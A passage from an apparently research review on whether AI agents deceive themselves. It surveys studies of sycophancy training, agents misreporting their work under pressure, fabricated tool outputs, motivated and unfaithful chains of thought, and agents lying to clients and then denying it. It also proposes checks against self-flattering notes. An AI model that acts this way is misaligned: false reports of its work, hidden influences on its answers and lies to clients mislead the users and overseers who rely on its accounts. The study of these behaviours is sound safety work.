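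This makes it harder to say what counts as a motive. The nearest equivalent may be that training strengthened a false belief because the belief raised the reward. By contrast, if developers removed every failure from the training data, the agent would be misinformed, because it never had the evidence to correct its belief.

Researchers also disagree about what it means for an AI system to believe something. *Truthful AI* suggests looking for beliefs that predict what a system does when it acts competently and that correspond to the computations behind its behaviour. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes a purely behavioural definition by Ward and colleagues, in which an agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true, and would act differently if it observed the claim to be false.

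The behavioural definition is easy to test, since researchers can change what the agent observes and see whether it behaves differently. But it doesn't allow an agent to hold two contradictory beliefs at once, so it can't settle the dispute between Mele and the psychologists Gur and Sackeim over whether self-deceivers hold such beliefs. The definition also makes it hard to distinguish an agent that overrates itself from one that knows the odds and acts boldly.

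Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in a survey also called *AI Deception*, try to avoid the problem by defining deception through its effects, whether or not the system intends to deceive. But their formal definition still compares the listener's belief with the system's own, so a system that believed its own false report wouldn't be deceiving anyone who accepted it.

To tell whether an agent has deceived itself, researchers have to know whether it believes what it says or is lying. Smith and Chughtai (2025) point out that even distinguishing strategic deception from simpler behaviour requires claims about a model's beliefs and goals. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" when researchers can't tell what a model takes to be true. In that case, self-deception is undefined in the same way.

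### What should reduce the bias

If selective notes are the problem, a separate program could record every test result where the agent can't edit it. The agent that logged only 40% of its failures would then see that its success rate was 50%. If the full record is too long to read, a count of attempts would help, as long as the agent knows that its notes omit only failures.

Developers could also reward accurate recall by asking the agent how many tests it failed and comparing its answer with the record. In the example with two sessions, hiding a failure gains 5 points. If developers checked one note in ten and deducted 60 points for a missing failure, the average deduction for hiding one would be 6 points, so honest notes would score higher. Giving both sessions the same score would remove the motive without any checks.

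In Hagenbach and Koessler's model, bad news is easier to hide when notes can be lost by accident. A strict limit on the length of an agent's notes might have a similar effect, so developers could require an entry, however short, for every test. A missing entry would then be grounds for suspicion in a later session.

None of this would stop an agent from skipping the test or explaining away the result. To prevent both, developers would have to require the test and reward the agent for accurately predicting how well its finished work will do.

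## Evidence from language models: biased reasoning and misreported deception

When an agent reports that a broken program works, the user sees only the false statement. The agent may first have reasoned in a biased way, for example by blaming a failed test on the testing software because it was working towards the conclusion that its fix was good. It may also have come to believe that the program works, in which case it would still rate the program as working if asked separately, when it had nothing to gain.

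A model can lie without reasoning badly, and biased reasoning can still lead to a true belief. Self-deception requires a false belief, so even many false statements from a model don't show that it deceives itself, because it may not believe them.

Finding out what a model believes is hard. One test in *Telling FIBS* (2026) counts a model as believing a statement if it is good at predicting a set of training texts that it could predict well only by having learned that the statement is true. This test works for well-known facts but is less useful for self-deception, because a model that learned a fact from some texts and its opposite from others might count as believing both. Most other researchers ask the model how likely a statement is to be true, or look for information in its activations.

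### Training that changes claims more than beliefs

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) tested whether training a model to please people changes what it believes or only what it claims. The study compared each of two small Llama models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate highly. The model played a shop assistant helping a customer who wanted a product with a certain feature. The customer could see only the prices, while the assistant was told that the cheapest product had the feature, that it lacked the feature, or neither.

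| Assistant's information about the cheapest product | Claimed it had the feature, before training | Claimed it had the feature, after training |
|---|---|---|
| It has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

These figures are for Llama 3 8B. To measure belief, Liang and colleagues asked a separate multiple-choice question and used the probability the model gave each answer. Training changed the model's beliefs much less than its claims, and it made most of the extra claims when its belief was low. They conclude that the model had stopped being committed to reporting the truth, more than it had become confused about it.

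They summarise this with a Bullshit Index, named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth:

BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

Here p is the probability the model gives to a statement, y is 1 if the model claims the statement is true and 0 if it claims the statement is false, and r is the correlation between p and y. Suppose a model gives each of five products a 0.9 probability of having the feature, and each of five others a 0.1 probability.

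- If it claims the feature only for the first five, r is 1 and the index is 0.
- If training leads it to claim the feature for nine of the ten, and its beliefs stay the same, r falls to 0.33 and the index rises to 0.67.
- If training also raises its belief to 0.9 for the four extra products, its claims match its beliefs again and the index is back to 0.

A model that had deceived itself would therefore score low on the index. In the experiment, the index rose by 0.285 after training, which is good evidence that the model was making false statements without believing them.

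The test made it easy for the model to keep track of the truth, though, because all its information about the product was in its prompt. An agent judging its own work has no such record to check. False claims rose most when the assistant had no information, much as people in Engelmann and colleagues' experiments were most prone to wishful thinking when the evidence was unclear. But those people changed their judgement, while the model mainly changed what it told the customer.

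Training also increased paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns while leaving out its risks. A model can palter without holding a false belief. After training, paltering did nearly twice as much harm to customers' choices as before.

### Misreporting under pressure

More recent and capable agents also give false accounts of their work. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave nine models everyday jobs in simulated email, shopping and music apps. They made 477 variants of 257 tasks. Each variant put the agent under some kind of pressure and had a matched version without that pressure. An AI judge compared the agent's reports with the record of what it had seen and done. Honest admissions of failure did not count as deception.

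In the runs where the judge reached a verdict, Claude Opus 5 never misled the user. GPT-6 Astra misled the user in 1.7% of these runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 15.0%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.8%.

| Pressure | What the agent faced | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | An order that conflicted with the user's request | 190 |
| Tool or file corruption | A broken file, or a tool that returned errors or altered data | 123 |
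| Performance | A limit on how often it could look things up | 55 |
| Sycophancy | A competing preference or premise | 48 |
| Sponsorship | A reason to favour particular options | 47 |
| Self-preservation | A threat to its future eligibility | 14 |

For most models, authority produced the largest number of deceptive reports, and corrupted tools and files also produced many. But these two categories make up 66% of the variants, so they would produce most of the deceptive reports even if every kind of pressure had the same effect. Zhang and colleagues therefore don't claim that one kind of pressure is stronger than another. The rates above cover only runs under pressure, so they don't show how often the same agents would have misreported without it.

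One follow-up varied the pressure by delaying the order. It used 24 tasks on which Gemini 3.8 Flash had misled the user after receiving an order at the start. When the order arrived two turns later, the agent misled the user in 12 of 23 runs. An early order may shape the agent's plan more than a late one. But the researchers had picked tasks on which the agent had already misled the user, so some of the fall would probably have happened without the delay. When they scheduled the order for turn 15, the agent misled the user in six runs, and in four of those it never received the order.

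All this is evidence of false or misleading statements. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota of email searches, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. In another, Claude Sonnet 4.5 added songs to a playlist but gave up removing others after a notice threatened its future eligibility. It then marked the job complete and mentioned only the additions. The judge counts an omission like this as concealment only if the agent had already seen the missing fact, so the agent had the information it needed to report accurately. But the judge assesses only the report, not the agent's intentions, and the agent may have lost track of that information during a long job.

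In the strangest case, GLM 5.3 FlashX was trying to return some goods when it wrote made-up tool outputs and return numbers into its response, then reported success. This resembles what happened in Chew and colleagues' experiment, where people remembered solving puzzles they had failed. But we could call it a false belief only if we knew that the model took the invented outputs for real ones.

Zhang and colleagues also trained probes that detected false reports quite well, but the probes used the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the transcripts. They can therefore show that a model reading the transcripts can detect a false report, but they can't show what the agent believed when it wrote one.

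### Reasoning towards a trained answer

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, looked for bias in the reasoning itself. They used reinforcement learning to train a habit into Llama 3 8B, then told it to follow written principles that required the opposite. They did this in five settings, each with a different habit: complying with harmful requests, choosing safe options, choosing risky ones, taking a small reward now, or waiting for a larger one.

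In each of ten rounds of training, the model wrote 16 answers to every question. Training then made answers like the highest-scoring one more likely and answers like the lowest-scoring one less likely. The score depended on the answer and its format, so training did not directly reward sound reasoning.

To measure motivated reasoning, the researchers gave a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the principles, the question and the chain of thought. They had it score the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated), based on signs such as vague statements and jumps in logic. As a check, one researcher scored 50 examples by hand. The two scores matched exactly in 27 cases and were within one point in 46.

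In all five settings, motivated reasoning increased over training as the model followed the principles less often. For example, a model with the principle of seeking the greatest long-term benefit chose the immediate reward. It played down the larger, later reward by reasoning that "I may not even need it in a year". Howe and Carroll also found that such reasoning can mislead a small model that monitors it.

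The settings about risk provide the best evidence that this was more than poor reasoning. A model trained to prefer safe options twisted its principles to defend them, and one trained to prefer risky options did the same with the opposite principles. The direction of the bias depended on what training had rewarded, which fits Bénabou and Tirole's signs of motivated belief.

The size of the effect is less certain. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment only once, on a single small model. The judge's scores rose with disobedience, so the judge may have been scoring partly on whether the model broke the principles. In four of the five settings, the prompt also had the model state its preferred answer before considering the principles, which encouraged it to defend that answer. When the researchers simply told the model to follow the principles, it obeyed more often, although its obedience still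 declined over training in most settings.

These results show biased reasoning, but they don't show that the models held false beliefs. Howe and Carroll point out that a chain of thought may be an accurate record of biased reasoning, or carefully argued text that has little to do with how the model reached its answer. Nobody asked the trained models whether they believed their own arguments. A choice between a reward now and a larger one later may not involve any fact the model could be wrong about.

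An instruction can have a similar effect without further training. In *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), eight models reasoned about risks with or without an instruction to pursue profit. With the instruction, the share of cases in which a model admitted the risk, dismissed it on financial grounds and let matters continue rose from 6.4% to 11.9%. More than 99% of the chains of thought acknowledged the risk either way, so the models had not convinced themselves that it didn't exist. Without the instruction, 56% of them cited profit as a reason to raise the alarm, for example because a lawsuit would be more expensive than an investigation. The increase may reflect biased reasoning, or the models may just have given profit the extra weight that their instructions seemed to call for.

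### A hint that the reasoning leaves out

A chain of thought can also omit whatever influenced the answer. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three small models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert had picked answer A. They kept only the cases in which the chain of thought didn't mention the hint, and trained a probe to predict which answer the hint had favoured from the model's activations at the end of its reasoning. The probe was right more than 86% of the time for Qwen and Gemma and less often for Llama, compared with 20% to 25% for guessing.

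In one setting with Qwen, the probe's accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell almost to chance in the middle, and rose to 95% near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer.

The model had this information and did not report it, but it had hidden nothing from itself, because the hint was still in the prompt, where the model could read it at any time. This differs from von Hippel and Trivers's idea that people keep the truth outside awareness. The probe also did well when the model ignored the hint, so finding the hint in the activations doesn't show that the hint affected the answer.

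The hint also differs from what a self-deceiver hides from herself, which is evidence against what she wants to believe. The hint is an expert's opinion in favour of the answer the model chose. A closer test would probe the model's activations for the answer it gives without the hint. If that answer were still readable there while the model's reasoning supported a different one, the model would look more like someone arguing against her own better judgement.

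Mirtaheri and Belkin measured the hint's influence in another way, classing reasoning as motivated if the model gave the hinted answer but chose a different one without the hint. A second probe, applied before the model had written any reasoning, predicted these cases with a score between 65% and 82%, where guessing scores 50%. This suggests that the model sometimes leans towards an answer before it writes an argument for it.

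In the most effective hint, the model appeared to have already given the answer and was then asked to explain its reasoning. This is similar to the position of Festinger and Carlsmith's participants, who had already told someone that the task was enjoyable.

But a sensible student might also change an answer on an expert's advice, so doing this is not necessarily biased. The fault is that the model presents its answer as if the advice had played no part. The experiment therefore shows incomplete and sometimes biased reasoning, but no evidence that the model holds a false belief about the hint.

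### Do agents lose track of their own lies?

Ying and colleagues make the most direct claim of self-deception. In their experiment, agents based on six models competed for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each agent's prompt listed its true skills, costs and delivery times, which the client couldn't see. For example, a junior developer might fit the client's budget but need 21 days for a job due in 14. Even when the instructions did not mention deception, every model made a false claim in at least 84% of its single-message bids.

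After bidding, an agent could review what had happened and rewrite its own instructions. Some agents did this freely, while others received advice either to stay honest or to deceive. In a smaller analysis of three agents and ten scenarios, the researchers compared each agent's assessment of its own honesty with the verdict of an AI auditor that could see the profile.

After free or honesty-guided revision, the agents recognised all of their deceptive claims, but after deception-guided revision, Gemini recognised 67% and Qwen 70%. The agents never labelled an honest claim as deceptive. Ying and colleagues suggest that the agents' safety training conflicted with their need to win, and that the agents resolved the conflict by overlooking their own lies.

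There are simpler explanations. These agents received advice to win at all costs, including the line "Ethics are secondary to victory". An agent that follows such advice may also deceive whoever asks about its honesty. Or it may detect that a claim doesn't match its profile but call this something milder than lying. Kimi, for instance, described its misleading information as bluffing, and Qwen said it was following instructions to win. Both had admitted their deception, though, so these examples show how agents make excuses but don't explain why agents sometimes deny lying.

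The profile is an even bigger problem for the self-deception reading because it was in the prompt, with a note that these were the agent's true values. An agent that believed its own bid would be like a student who has forgotten her bad mark while holding the marked test. This is possible, but the results can be explained without it. The experiment shows that agents made false statements to a client and, in some cases, may then have made false statements about those statements. Galeotti and colleagues' experiment on cheating left a similar doubt.

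A better test would give a fresh copy of the model the bid and the profile, without the advice to win, and ask only whether the two match. If the copy detected the mismatch, the earlier denial probably came from the instructions or the choice of words. If it didn't, the original model might also have failed to detect it.

In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) did something similar with three other models. They asked each model to rate how likely its own answers were to be correct, which they call belief, and how firmly it could defend them, which they call commitment.

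When the instructions asked for a false answer, the models' average belief in their deceptive answers was between 0.05 and 0.12, where 0.05 was the lowest possible rating. Their average commitment to those answers was higher, between 0.21 and 0.52. When the instructions also asked them to sound as certain as possible, commitment rose to between 0.59 and 0.85, but belief stayed low.

Low ratings are less surprising when a model has just been told to lie, so Asad and colleagues also used tasks that pressured the model without asking for anything false. They then removed the original instructions and showed the model only the question and its own answer. Qwen and GLM gave their deceptive answers average ratings of 0.16 to 0.56, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 for their other answers. An average near 0.56 may mean that the model was unsure of its answer rather than lying outright. But most of these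 ratings suggest that the model could recognise its false statements as doubtful, which is evidence against self-deception.

Further training didn't remove this ability. The researchers trained Qwen on nearly 22,000 examples of unethical choices. On one set of tasks, when shown an honest and a deceptive response and asked which it would be more likely to give, it then picked the deceptive one 74% of the time, up from 31% before training. But it still recognised 95% to 99% of its deceptive responses, compared with 88% to 95% before. The training contained no advice to deceive, so it doesn't exactly replicate what happened to Ying and colleagues' agents, but it shows that a model can become more willing to deceive without becoming worse at recognising when it has done so.

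The results from Asad and colleagues also suggest why a model may gain little from a false belief. When people compared two deceptive answers to the same question, in 78% of cases they said they would be more likely to follow the one with higher commitment. The models could raise their commitment without raising their belief. Unlike the liars in Trivers's hypothesis, a model that writes text also has no voice or posture that could reveal its deception.

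### False answers that a model rates as true

Asad and colleagues did find high belief in false answers in one group of models, which other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions wrongly whenever the prompt contained an irrelevant cue, such as a female name. Two of these models, versions of Gemma and Qwen, gave their wrong answers average belief ratings of 0.84 and 0.87. Without the cue, both answered correctly at least 90% of the time.

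This is the closest any of these studies comes to finding a false belief in a model that has the information to correct it, but it is still not clearly self-deception. The trainers taught the wrong answers directly, so the models are more like pupils with a bad textbook than a student who hides a mark because she wants to pass.

The model's high rating of its wrong answer may not reflect a false belief either. A model that has learned to answer questions wrongly when it sees a cue may also answer wrongly when asked whether it was right. To check this, the researchers could show the same model its wrong answer without the cue. If it then rated the answer as false, the high rating was probably part of the trained response.

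### Lessons that agents write for themselves

The evidence so far shows errors in the notes that agents keep between sessions, but not self-flattering ones. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, gave 11 recent models the record of a past job and had them write a lesson from it. In the record, an agent had chosen between two tools. The better one had succeeded in 80% to 93% of earlier runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%, but either could succeed or fail by chance in this run. A fresh session of the same model then read one note, saw the result of the last run and the full record of both tools, and chose a tool for the next run.

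| Note that the new session read after the better tool had failed by chance | Chose the worse tool |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant fact | 0.4% |
| A lesson written as if the tool had succeeded | 0.4% |
| A lesson written from the failure | 11.6% |
| The same, with advice to judge the decision and not its outcome | 7.5% |
| A lesson written under one instruction for successes and failures, with the option to change nothing | 3.1% |

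In some sessions, one unlucky failure was enough to make the model reject the better tool, even though it had access to hundreds of earlier runs. A lucky success with the worse tool had almost no such effect. Zimmermann found the opposite in people, who retained good news better than bad.

The effect can be explained without a motive. The standard instruction for writing a lesson after a failure was to include ways to recover, which implies that something needs fixing. Using the same instruction for successes and failures, and adding the option to change nothing, removed most of the effect.

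Some of the switching may also have been sensible. Unless the record included a statement that failures were unrelated, a recent failure could mean that the tool was currently broken. The effect was about 18 percentage points without that statement and about 4 points with it. The effect also varied widely between models. It was clear in six, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3, and reached 35 points in one of them. It was below 10 points in the other five, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

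Nakayashiki asked the models only which tool they would use, not how reliable they thought each tool was, so the experiment shows biased decisions but not necessarily false beliefs. It also does not contradict the memory game, because the session that wrote the lesson had nothing to gain by making the next session too optimistic.

Repeated rewriting can also spoil an agent's notes. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), agents that had to keep condensing their experiences into general lessons did worse than agents that could choose what to do with their experiences. The agents with a choice mostly kept the original records, which can still be used to check a general lesson against what happened.
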